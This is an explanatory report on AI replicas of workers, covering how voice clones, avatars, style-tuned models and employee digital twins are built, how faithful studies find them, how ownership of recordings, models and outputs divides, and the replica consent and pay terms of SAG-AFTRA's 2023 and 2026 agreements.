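# AI Replicas of Individual Workers: Contracts, Ownership and Consent

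## What is an AI replica of a worker, and how is one made?

An AI replica of a worker is a computer system built from one person's face, voice, writing or work records that can do some of that person's work in their absence. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, recorded speech in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company whose software reads text aloud. Two years later, a friend sent her a link to "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice on the company's website. "It is my voice," she said in BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*. In 2025 she learned that the train operator ScotRail was putting Iona on its trains.

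Developers now make several kinds of replica. A face-and-body replica puts a person's image into scenes they never filmed. A voice clone is a speech model that reads new text in a particular person's voice. A style-tuned model is a language or image model adjusted on one person's work so that its output resembles theirs. An employee digital twin is an AI agent (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) that uses an employee's messages, documents and past decisions to answer or act as the employee would.

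Contracts and statutes mostly use the term "digital replica" for a copy of someone's voice or appearance that produces a performance the person did not give. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) proposes a wider definition that covers any persistent, reusable system, tied to an identifiable person, that can generate voice, appearance, behaviour or expressive style without that person performing at the time. This definition includes replicas of office workers, whose way of making decisions is usually worth more to an employer than their appearance. It excludes face filters, which need a live person behind them, and one-off fake videos.

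Some systems take over a person's work without copying anyone in particular. Firms train pooled models on the output of many workers, such as thousands of customer calls, and these models reproduce good practice but not the identity of any caller or agent. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks like a person but matches no identifiable performer. *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin from the American screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, excludes any character that is voiced by a live performer or resembles an actual one. ReadSpeaker gave its voice Iona an invented name and a computer-generated portrait of a red-haired woman in a Scottish landscape, but the company told BBC News that "human voice talent" lies behind all its programmes. Iona would therefore not qualify as a synthetic performer under the union's definition.

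### Faces and voices

Film studios have usually started from a scan. Cameras or sensors measure the performer's face and body, software turns the measurements into a three-dimensional figure, and animators or an AI system move that figure through a new scene. The studio keeps the scan and can use it again. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* warns actors to expect requests to be scanned. A studio can also work from footage it already has.

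Commercial avatar makers ask for much less. HeyGen, which sells talking-head videos to businesses, uses a photograph for the person's appearance, a recording to clone the voice, and 15 seconds of video to capture how the person moves, according to its *Avatar V* (2026). HeyGen's *Custom Avatar Maker* adds a separate video in which the person consents. The customer then types a script and receives a video of the person speaking it. Binker Cosen cites a 2025 guide with higher requirements of 15 to 50 photographs or at least ten 10-second clips. In one of several such cases in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), a marketing executive at Wasabi, a cloud storage company, used her avatar to address a sales team in Tokyo in Japanese.

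Voice cloning splits the job between a large model that serves every speaker and a small description of one of them. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, set out the usual sequence:

1. A program called a speaker encoder turns a sample of the person's speech into a list of numbers, the speaker profile.
2. An acoustic model, which its makers have already trained on other people's speech, combines the profile with new text and predicts what the sound should be like.
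3. A vocoder converts that prediction into audio.

The part of a voice clone that is specific to one worker can be tiny compared with the shared model it relies on. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, trained their shared model on 6.1 million hours of speech, using reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds as examples of the voice to imitate. Their encoder represents a speaker as 192 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, and the system runs in real time on a phone. Someone who already has the shared model therefore needs very little else to clone a worker's voice.

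That profile may hold more than the voice. The same team's earlier *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more detailed profile that also captured background noise, the length of the clip, where the pauses fell and the exact words spoken. The engineers had to filter it statistically, keeping mainly what differs between speakers, before they could train a good clone. ZONOS3-Mini can also skip the profile and work directly from an encoded clip, in which case it also copies the rhythm of the speech and the sound of the room.

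Older voice-cloning systems required a large set of recordings from each speaker. Sun and colleagues date the change to the arrival of neural networks in the late 2010s, which cut the requirement first to modest amounts and then to seconds. In tests of *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), a research system, listeners rated similarity to the real speaker at 3.87 out of 5 when the system had two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight, so extending the clip past about six seconds added almost nothing.

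ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, recommends one to two minutes of good audio for an instant clone, though it accepts ten seconds. For its "professional" clone, it recommends 30 to 180 minutes. ElevenLabs says it does not train a model on the customer's voice to make an instant clone; the system infers the voice's characteristics on the spot. For a professional clone, the company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on the recordings. This training encodes the voice in the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output.

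Some buyers still pay for studio recordings. In December 2025 ScotRail began replacing its announcement voice, Iona, with one made from recordings of an employee, Vannessa Sloan, who recorded hundreds of words, sentences, sounds and station names in 18 sessions, according to RailUK's *ScotRail launches new voice announcements on Class 380 trains*. ReadSpeaker supplied the technology for both voices, but the new one runs only on ScotRail's own systems.

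### Writing and office work

Developers also use fine-tuning to make a style-tuned model. The developer collects a person's articles, emails or drawings and cuts them into examples. A training program has the model predict each example, compares the prediction with what the person produced, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model's new text or images tend to follow that person's habits, even on subjects the person never covered. The developer can store the result as a complete new model or as a small add-on file that works with the original.

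Add-ons can be very small. Clark and colleagues made one for each of 14 accents, and each has 8.9 million adjustable numbers, about one per cent of the size of the speech model it modifies. A user can turn the add-on's strength up or down. These add-ons capture accents rather than individuals, but they illustrate how pushing a model towards one style can make it worse at its underlying job. At full strength, the average share of wrongly rendered words rose from 3.7 to 14.3 per cent, and at 70 per cent strength it was near 6 per cent.

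*AI ‘digital Twins’ In The Workplace* (Brennan, 2026) defines employee digital twins as systems "trained to replicate an individual employee's communication style, judgement patterns and decision-making". The word "trained" is a little misleading, since a twin can be made without changing a model's weights.

One way to build a twin is to make a searchable archive of the employee's documents and messages. Software divides them into short passages and indexes each by meaning. When a colleague asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them, along with the question, to an ordinary language model, which uses them to write an answer. The company stores the archive and its index. If it removes a document, later answers no longer draw on it.

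Another way to make a replica is from a written description of the person. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to extract two plain text files from chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots. One file covers the procedures, standards and rules of thumb the person works by, and the other covers how the person communicates. An AI agent loads both before it starts a task. For an engineer who reviews code, the work file might include an instruction to check authentication and input validation before raising anything minor. A user who thinks "he would not say that" can type in a correction, and the software adds it to the file. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the result faithfully reproduces anybody.

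There is no standard minimum amount of material for making a replica. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, made his from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and more than 1,000 employees can now consult it. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, used about two million words, The Straits Times reports. Both men copied themselves, whereas a gaming media company in Shandong, in eastern China, kept an employee's copy after he resigned, with his consent, to answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets and send calendar invitations. A product manager interviewed by Hou (2026) in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* pointed out that a copy like this stays as it was when it was made, while the person goes on learning.

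### The recording, the model and the output

A contract about a replica can cover the recordings or documents used to make a model, the model itself, and the model's output. People often confuse these. For example, Claridge (2025) wrote in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* that ReadSpeaker sold Potter's recording to ScotRail. But ScotRail put a text-to-speech voice on its trains, which can announce a station that nobody mentioned in the studio. ElevenLabs describes a clone as "a representation of a voice, not a recording of it".

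Because the recordings, the model and its output are separate, the model still works if a company deletes the recordings, and the announcements it has already generated remain if the company then deletes the model. Binker Cosen points out that deleting one person's replica may not remove everything, because some platforms also ask to use customers' material to train their general models, where its influence is hard to find or check.

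Different people can hold rights at each stage. Copyright is the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt and distribute a work such as a text, a picture or a sound recording. It protects the work, not the voice or skill behind it. Suppose a freelance voice artist in New York records a script for a software company. The scriptwriter may own the copyright in the words. Copyright in the sound recording may begin with the artist, the producer or both, and the contract will usually say who ends up owning it. If the artist signs an assignment, she transfers her ownership to the company and then needs its permission to use the recording herself. If she grants a licence, she keeps ownership and gives the company permission to use the recording, which she can limit to a purpose, a period or a territory. Performers can license whole replicas in the same way. SAG-AFTRA tells video game performers that they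 may own a replica made outside their employment and license it to the producer.

If the company had employed the artist, she would probably have had nothing to assign. Under the American work-made-for-hire rule, an employer is the legal author and owner of works that employees create as part of their jobs. British employers also generally own what their staff create at work, unless they have agreed otherwise.

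Her recording is also personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law gives people rights over how organisations use such information, and those rights do not pass to whoever buys the copyright. Similarly, an employer can own the copyright in an office worker's emails and still owe the worker duties over how it uses them.

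The software company will normally claim the model as its own, since its engineers wrote the code and ran the training. Whether it was entitled to make the model is a separate question that depends largely on what the artist agreed to. Potter and ReadSpeaker disagree about this. She told Brady, a reporter for the radio station LBC, that she had worked on standard terms, which signed her rights in the recordings over to ReadSpeaker. She has also said the company told her the work was for accessibility and e-learning software. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports ReadSpeaker's reply that the two sides "have a contract regarding the use of her voice". All of this could be true without settling the dispute, because ReadSpeaker could own the recordings and still lack permission to build a voice from them and sell it.

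When a customer of the software company types an advertisement, the New York artist's clone reads it. The customer may own the words, but whether anyone owns copyright in the generated sound varies by country. The voice is recognisably hers, so the right of publicity may apply. In many US states, this right lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. It can give her a claim over the advertisement even if she owns neither the recording nor the model. Potter has no directly equivalent right. Jennifer Cass, a partner at the law firm Dentons, told BBC News in 2025 that "there is no protection for image and voice in the UK", meaning no dedicated right of this kind.

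Ownership of an office twin is harder to divide. The employer probably owns the documents, and often the instruction file too, but the file may describe habits of judgement that the employee brought from earlier jobs and will take to the next one. Brennan places the twin "somewhere between personal data, skills, and intellectual property". Few employment contracts mention it.

Where the law gives workers no rights over their replicas, a contract still can, but a single performer or clerk seldom has the leverage to negotiate one. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with one or more employers on behalf of a group of workers, and the agreement binds the employers towards everyone it covers. It commonly sets minimum terms, and individuals may negotiate better ones. A union can bargain separately over the scan, the model and each later use, and it can win its members a say over replicas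 that their employers own.

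## How well can a replica stand in for the person?

How good a replica is affects both what a worker can ask for it and what she has to fear from it. Researchers have mostly tested one skill at a time, by playing cloned speech to listeners, showing imitated prose to readers, or giving a replica a questionnaire that the person has also filled in. Many of the systems they used date from 2024 or 2025, so a developer starting in December 2026 could probably build a replica that does better on some of these tests.

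### Voices and faces

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' instant service to clone 220 American speakers from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning that any were synthetic, and asked whether both came from the same person. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, and for 83 per cent of pairs in which one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent, so the listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

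Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real clips and 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a narrator's clone would face a much harder test over a whole audiobook.

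Listeners did worse still in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The team cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each. Fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. In a further experiment, also with fifty listeners, the team added 40 voices that ElevenLabs' software had invented rather than cloned. This time listeners judged 70 per cent of the clones and 72 per cent of the real voices to be human, but only 39 per cent of the invented ones. So in 2024, when the team ran these tests, companies that wanted a convincing voice still had a reason to copy a real person, and voice artists could sell them that voice.

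Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned speech, which took away some clues and may explain why their listeners did worse than Barrington's. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

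All these listeners were strangers to the speakers, and they heard single sentences or short answers. Station announcements involve little more than that. The tests did not cover whether a clone could play a character or follow a director's notes.

Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people could not tell AI-generated head shots from photographs. For video, accuracy ranged from barely better than guessing to 80 per cent or more for fabricated political speeches. These experiments tested whether viewers could spot a fake, not whether an actor's replica can act a scene convincingly.

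### Writing

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage.

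The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the human writers were imitating.

Readers compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's own version. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as lay readers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the machine.

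| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted models | Odds ratio, fine-tuned models | Share choosing the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| Lay readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratio divides the odds that readers chose a machine passage by the odds that they chose a human one. This makes a preference look larger than percentages do. A split of 74 to 26, for example, gives a ratio of about eight. The experts' odds ratio of 0.16 for style means that they chose the prompted models' passages less than three times in ten. Lay readers preferred the machines' writing even before fine-tuning, though they had no clear preference on style.

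Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the $81 excludes the work of steering and editing the text into a book. Authors who had written little were about as easy to copy as prolific ones. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models and 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

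The experiment compared the fine-tuned models' writing with other writers' imitations, not with the original author's own work. It therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled imitator over about a page, but not whether readers would choose the model's writing over the author's next book. The researchers also supplied the content of every passage. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the average across 30 authors is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

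### People who know the person

Colleagues and regular clients are harder to fool than strangers. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model and about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several clones of the volunteer. They then compared the clones' replies to 60 questions with the volunteer's own. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one clone's replies above the real ones. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first more often than any clone's.

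The clones that did best with the friends combined fine-tuning with a search of the old messages. Fine-tuning helped most with the tone of casual chat, and the search with opinions and preferences. A twin that works only from an archive may therefore reproduce the person's views but not their tone. In *IMPersona* (2025), which also used judges who knew the person, the best fine-tuned clone with a memory passed 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best clone that relied on prompting.

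A live conversation gives a clone more chances to make mistakes. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from the lead author's archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part in text chats of up to ten minutes with two hidden players, one of whom was supposed to be him. When the players were the system and a friend imitating him, the judges mistook the system for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the players were the system and the man himself, the judges correctly picked him in 13 of 20 rounds.

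Neither result is distinguishable from chance. But when Wellyanto and colleagues had people imitate their friends, with no AI involved, the judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is also indistinguishable from chance. Ten minutes of typing about how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper evidently reveals little about who is typing, so a clone can pass such a test without being a very faithful copy.

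The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a favourite phrase that came too early in the conversation. One friend called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, but he said the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers suspect that their instructions to the model to stay on topic were partly responsible.

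### Opinions and decisions

An employee digital twin has to reproduce both the person's judgement and their tone. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as 85 per cent relative accuracy, meaning the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public set of some 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, reached 88 per cent on the same kind of measure, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects researchers had found in the people themselves.

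Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a particular job. They scored each participant's AI twin on how close its answers came to the person's, from 0 for opposite ends of the scale to 1 for an exact match. If a person chose 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 for a model given no personal information. Even random answers scored 0.629.

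Scores like these can be high because people's answers bunch together. Suppose three employees rate a new rota 4, 5 and 6 out of 7. A program that answers 5 for everybody scores 0.89, even though its answers don't show which employees like the rota more than others. It also gets the group's average exactly right, because its two errors cancel out.

Peng and colleagues tested whether twins captured the differences between people by measuring, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means there was no such relation. The average was 0.20, against 0.15 for the demographic model. The 500 answers therefore added some information, but Peng's team compares the result to the correlation between height and intelligence. Park and colleagues had reported a much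 higher correlation because they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by agreeing with the statements most people agree with.

The twins' group averages are accurate only if individual errors cancel out, and often they did not. The twins' average differed reliably from the people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers showed knowledge that the people lacked, were more rational, and were more favorable to hiring by algorithm. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

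Peng's team tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got its best correlation, 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1. But the team built these twins from questionnaires and then tested them on quite different subjects. A twin given years of an employee's emails about the same decisions it has to make might do better.

### Twins at work

For people who answer surveys for a living, a questionnaire is a work task. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, recruited 88 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, and built a twin of each from three short surveys and some demographic questions. The twin predicted the worker's answers to 43 more questions. It answered in the worker's place only when the model assigned its prediction a probability above 75 per cent.

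The twins answered 51 per cent of the questions and were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. On the questions they left to the workers, their unused guesses were off by 1.47 points, so the threshold held back many of the worse answers. Chan and colleagues call this "a high degree of accuracy", but they did not compare the twins with a model given no information about the workers. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest such a model might have been nearly as accurate. Only 6 per cent of the workers fully trusted their twin, and 25 per cent did not trust it at all.

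Most office jobs involve more than picking a number on a scale. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that carry out digital work, lists human digital twins for professional work under future applications and names fidelity to the person and quality of work as separate things to verify. Circle's staff can consult Jeremy Allaire's twin, for example, but that isn't evidence of its fidelity to him or the quality of its work.

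Companies and researchers are already proposing uses that depend on replicas closely matching the people they represent. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Eightfold AI, which makes recruitment software, wants candidates' twins to take part in first interviews. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid, 2026) proposes that managers use replicas of real employees to forecast reactions to a new policy, and refers to having validated such a platform. If workplace twins behave like the survey twins, these forecasts would be doubtful for a whole department and even less reliable for a named employee.

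### Income and reputation

Replicas are most convincing to people who don't know the person, such as train passengers who hear her announcements or most readers of her writing. A replica can therefore take a worker's job even if it wouldn't fool her friends. On this evidence, the most exposed workers are voice artists who sell short, plain readings and writers paid to imitate someone else's style. There is less evidence that actors and audiobook narrators are exposed, mainly because these experiments did not test long performances.

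How closely a replica resembles an office worker may have little effect on that worker's wage. An employer who wants code reviewed needs its faults found, and a replica that gets the reviewer's opinions wrong can still find them because the underlying model can read code. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes the fear that a clone might replace or outperform its original, and a clone could outperform a worker without closely resembling them. Of the crowd workers in the study by Chan and colleagues, 43 per cent thought that systems like the researchers' could improve conditions for crowd workers, and 37 per cent thought they could do harm.

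A twin endangers a person's reputation when it is wrong and colleagues believe it. Wellyanto's system let an insult pass, and Peng's twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their originals did. If an employee's twin did the same in a meeting about redundancies, her colleagues could reasonably conclude that she had agreed. A voice clone can damage its original's reputation without making any mistake, because it reads whatever the customer types, including words the artist would have refused to record.

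## What do Hollywood's actors' agreements of 2023 and 2026 require?

SAG-AFTRA bargains over films, scripted television and streaming with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios. A deadlock over AI helped cause the actors' strike of 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The agreement that ended the dispute began in November 2023 and gave actors rights over their replicas. Its successor runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and amends the 2023 rules rather than replacing them.

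### From the scan to the screen

Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day to play a hotel receptionist, and also wants to scan her so that it can put her into scenes she never filmed. The scan would produce an employment-based digital replica, which SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) defines as a replica made in connection with an actor's job on a production, with her physical participation, to portray her in material she did not perform.

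A producer must give a performer 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or tell her when hiring her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. Her consent must be "clear and conspicuous". The consent clause can be part of her employment contract, but she must sign or initial it separately. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, adds in *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, that printing the clause in bold is not enough without a separate signature.

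Before 2023, the union says, producers sometimes surprised actors on set with scans and relied on fine print that covered an actor's "simulated likeness and voice". The union considers those older clauses void wherever they conflict with the agreement. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) tells actors with old scans that a studio needs their consent for any new use. But no arbitrator had ruled on the question when the union wrote its *FAQs on AI*.

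Even after agreeing to be scanned, the receptionist must consent again before her replica appears in new material, based on a "reasonably specific description" of that use. The agreement does not define "reasonably specific". A note that her character will walk past the lead in a hotel corridor would presumably be enough, but "any scenes the production may require" presumably would not. When members asked whether "reasonably" allowed vague descriptions, the union, itself a party to the agreement, said it was confident an arbitrator would require a specific one.

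The studio can obtain both consents in her original contract, as long as they cover only the thriller. If it later wants to use her replica in another film, it must describe the new use to her and obtain a new signature. It may not ask for that permission when it first hires her. This timing rule prevents blanket consent, because an actor who wants a part is in a poor position to refuse the terms attached to it.

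A narrow exception covers projects that a studio plans together, such as a trilogy. The producer may ask at the outset for permission to use an actor's replica in all three films, but it must identify each film and describe how the replica will be used in it. The actor's consent for the second film then counts only if she also works on that film or has died by the time production starts. For a television series, the union says, the producer must identify every episode and describe what the replica will do in it, which is hardly possible for episodes that haven't been written.

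The agreement never requires consent to a replica for stunts that would seriously endanger a person or for scenes in which nobody could recognise the actor, such as those with a masked character. It exempts these uses because studios already used digital doubles for them.

### Alterations and death

A studio also needs the receptionist's consent to alter her recorded performance, again with a reasonably specific description, unless the result stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The same exception applies to new material made with her replica.

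The agreement also exempts a long list of ordinary post-production work, including changes to make-up, costume, timing, pitch and continuity, and "an adjustment in dialogue". A producer may change a scene to sell the film in a particular market, and the agreement gives the example of removing talk of a plane crash from an airline version. Changes made to satisfy censors or broadcasters are exempt only if they make the material stricter. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could also alter an actor's voice and lip movements to fit a foreign language without asking her.

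If the receptionist dies, any consent she gave continues unless she limited it. For a new use, the producer must get consent from whoever holds her rights, usually her estate. It can ask the union instead only if it cannot identify or find that person. Some members objected to the union having this role and thought consent should end at death. The union replied that the law only weakly protects a dead performer's likeness, especially in films, so without the clause a studio that could not find an heir might go ahead without consent.

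### What the actor earns

The studio pays the actor for the time she spends being scanned, unless it is already paying her for that time. A scan on a day when she is also acting counts as working time. She receives a full day's pay for a scan on a separate day, or half a day's pay if the session lasts no more than four hours and the studio has arranged it around her schedule.

A producer that uses the replica pays the actor for the production days she would have needed to do the work herself. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, using objective criteria, and pays her usual daily rate, or the union minimum if that is higher, for each day.

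The minimum rate for a day performer was $1,246 a day in the year to June 2026. The new agreement raised it by 3 per cent on 1 July, to about $1,283. Suppose the receptionist is paid the minimum, is scanned on a separate day, and has her replica appear in scenes that would have taken her three days to film.

| Work | Calculation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on set | 1 × $1,283 | $1,283 |
| Scan on a separate day | 1 × $1,283 | $1,283 |
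| Replica scenes | 3 × $1,283 | $3,849 |
| Total before residuals | | $6,415 |

If she had negotiated $1,500 a day, the replica scenes alone would bring her $4,500.

She also receives residuals for the replica's work if it stays in the finished film and the same work done in person would have earned them. Where the residuals formula depends on time and salary, the studio counts four days of work, her one day on set plus the three replica days, up to any cap.

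A replica can still cost the studio less than the actor at the same daily rate, because the producer's estimate leaves out overtime, meal breaks, rest periods and the idle days between filming days, which studios sometimes have to pay for. The producer also decides how many days to count, and the union would have to go to arbitration to challenge a low estimate.

In several situations, an actor gets no extra pay for the use of her replica. One is when her fee would have covered the work anyway. In the agreement's example, an actor with a major role in an hour-long television programme works for three days, and her replica is used for the equivalent of another three. Her fee would have covered all six days, so she receives the same fee for working three.

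A studio also owes no extra payment when the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed. For example, a studio that films her in the front seat of a car can move her to the back seat. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, the entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto gives the example of *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and his grandson. She says Rogen would have received no extra pay if one of the two had been a replica acting beside him.

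Studios don't owe highly paid actors a set fee either, whether for scanning them or for using the replica, even in a different film. These actors work under Schedule F of the agreement, which covers, for example, actors guaranteed at least $80,000 for a cinema film under the 2023 thresholds. They can still refuse to let the replica appear in a different film, and can use that right to bargain for a payment.

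For everyone else, use of the replica in a different film is negotiable, with the day-performer rate as the minimum pay. If the studio wants the replica for work covered by another SAG-AFTRA agreement, that agreement's minimum applies.

### Replicas made outside the production

An actor can also commission a replica of herself and license it to studios. If a studio uses it in a film she does not work on, it is an independently created digital replica. So is a replica that a studio makes without her help for a film she has no part in. A studio cannot turn an employment-based replica into an independent one by using it in another film. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) states that a replica first made for a particular production "is and remains" employment-based.

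The difference used to matter a great deal for pay. Under the 2023 agreement, the producer needed the actor's written consent and had to bargain with her, but there was no minimum fee. She could legally accept $200 for a replica performance equivalent to the three days of work that earned the receptionist $3,849. The producer had to make pension and health contributions on whatever it paid her. A low fee could also hurt other actors, since a cheap replica might take a part that would have gone to someone working for the union minimum.

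The 2026 agreement makes the day-performer rate the minimum pay for a replica and adds residuals wherever a human performance would have earned them, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The summary mentions no estimate of how many days the actor would have worked. If the full terms contain none, a studio could still pay one day's minimum, about $1,283, for a replica that does several days' acting.

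Studios need no consent for an independently created replica when the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, would protect the use. The agreement lists comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works as such uses. The exception does not cover employment-based replicas, so a studio that scanned an actor it employed could not rely on it to put her replica in a satire.

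The definition is also limited to replicas that play a character, "and not as the natural performer himself/herself". If a studio generated a famous actor in a brief appearance as himself, this part of the agreement would not apply, and the actor would have to rely on the law.

### Background actors

Background actors, or extras, have the same right to 48 hours' notice and to a separately signed consent. The consent can go on the voucher that records their day's work. Extras who are scanned on a day without other work get a full day's pay. The studio can then use the replica in the background of the same film without paying a further fee.

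The agreement limits the use of extras' replicas in two ways. First, a studio may not use an extra's replica to avoid hiring that extra. According to the union, a studio that would have needed him for a week cannot scan him on Monday and send him home. Second, a studio may not use replicas to fill the minimum number of background jobs it must offer on union terms each day. In one of its regional schedules, the 2023 agreement raised that minimum from 22 to 25 for television and from 57 to 85 for films. On a film with a crowd of 500 under that schedule, this second rule would protect 85 of the jobs. The agreement exempts "tiling", in which a studio copies footage of a small group to make it look like a large one.

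An extra whose replica plays a speaking part or another principal role gets residuals and the day-performer minimum for each day the work would have taken. If the studio changes his lips or face so that he seems to speak a line, it must pay him as a day performer. To use his replica in another film, the studio has to ask him again later, and there is no trilogy exception for extras.

### What the studios kept

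The receptionist controls many uses of her replica, but the studio owns it. In its answers to members, the union acknowledges that an employer owns everything made from an actor's work on a film. It compares consent for a replica with the long-standing rule that a producer must ask and pay the actor before reusing a clip. In both cases, the actor's rights come from the union's agreement and limit what the owner can do with its property.

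When asked whether a producer could turn an actor down for refusing to be scanned, the union replied that "the short answer is yes". It defends this by saying that producers already made scans a condition of work and that actors now find out in time to decide. The agreement gives an actor more of a choice about the job than about the scan, which leaves open whether her consent is free. She can more easily refuse the use of her replica in later films, because the studio cannot ask for that until after it has hired her.

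The 2023 agreement did not stop studios from training AI on performances. The producers promised only to meet the union regularly and discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage used to train systems that generate synthetic performers. The union told members that it could not win a ban while courts and the US Copyright Office were still considering whether training required consent. It added that the writers' and directors' unions had not won one either. The union reserved the right to argue that such training was already unlawful.

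The union can take a breach of the replica rules to arbitration, but under the 2023 agreement an arbitrator could award only money. An actor who found her replica in a scene she had refused could win damages but could not use arbitration to have the scene removed.

### The changes of 2026

Negotiators met from 9 February to 15 March 2026 and again from 27 April to 2 May, when they reached a deal, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Many of its terms on replicas fix weaknesses in the 2023 agreement.

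The most important change in the 2026 agreement covers replicas made without a scan. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the actor's physical participation. By 2026 a studio could build a replica from the footage it had shot for the film. It could then have argued that the actor had taken no part in making the replica, which would not have counted as independently created either, because she was working on the film. The new agreement classifies a replica made from a production's own footage as employment-based, which gives the actor all the associated rights to consent and payment.

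The 2026 agreement also narrows the meaning of "scripted". A studio needs no consent for an alteration that keeps a performance substantially as scripted, but the 2023 text did not specify which script. Suppose the receptionist films a scene in which she gives a guest his key. Months later a writer changes the scene so that she threatens him, and the studio alters her words and expression to match. Under the 2023 text, the studio could have claimed that the new version was "as scripted". Now only a script she received on or before the last day she performed the scene counts.

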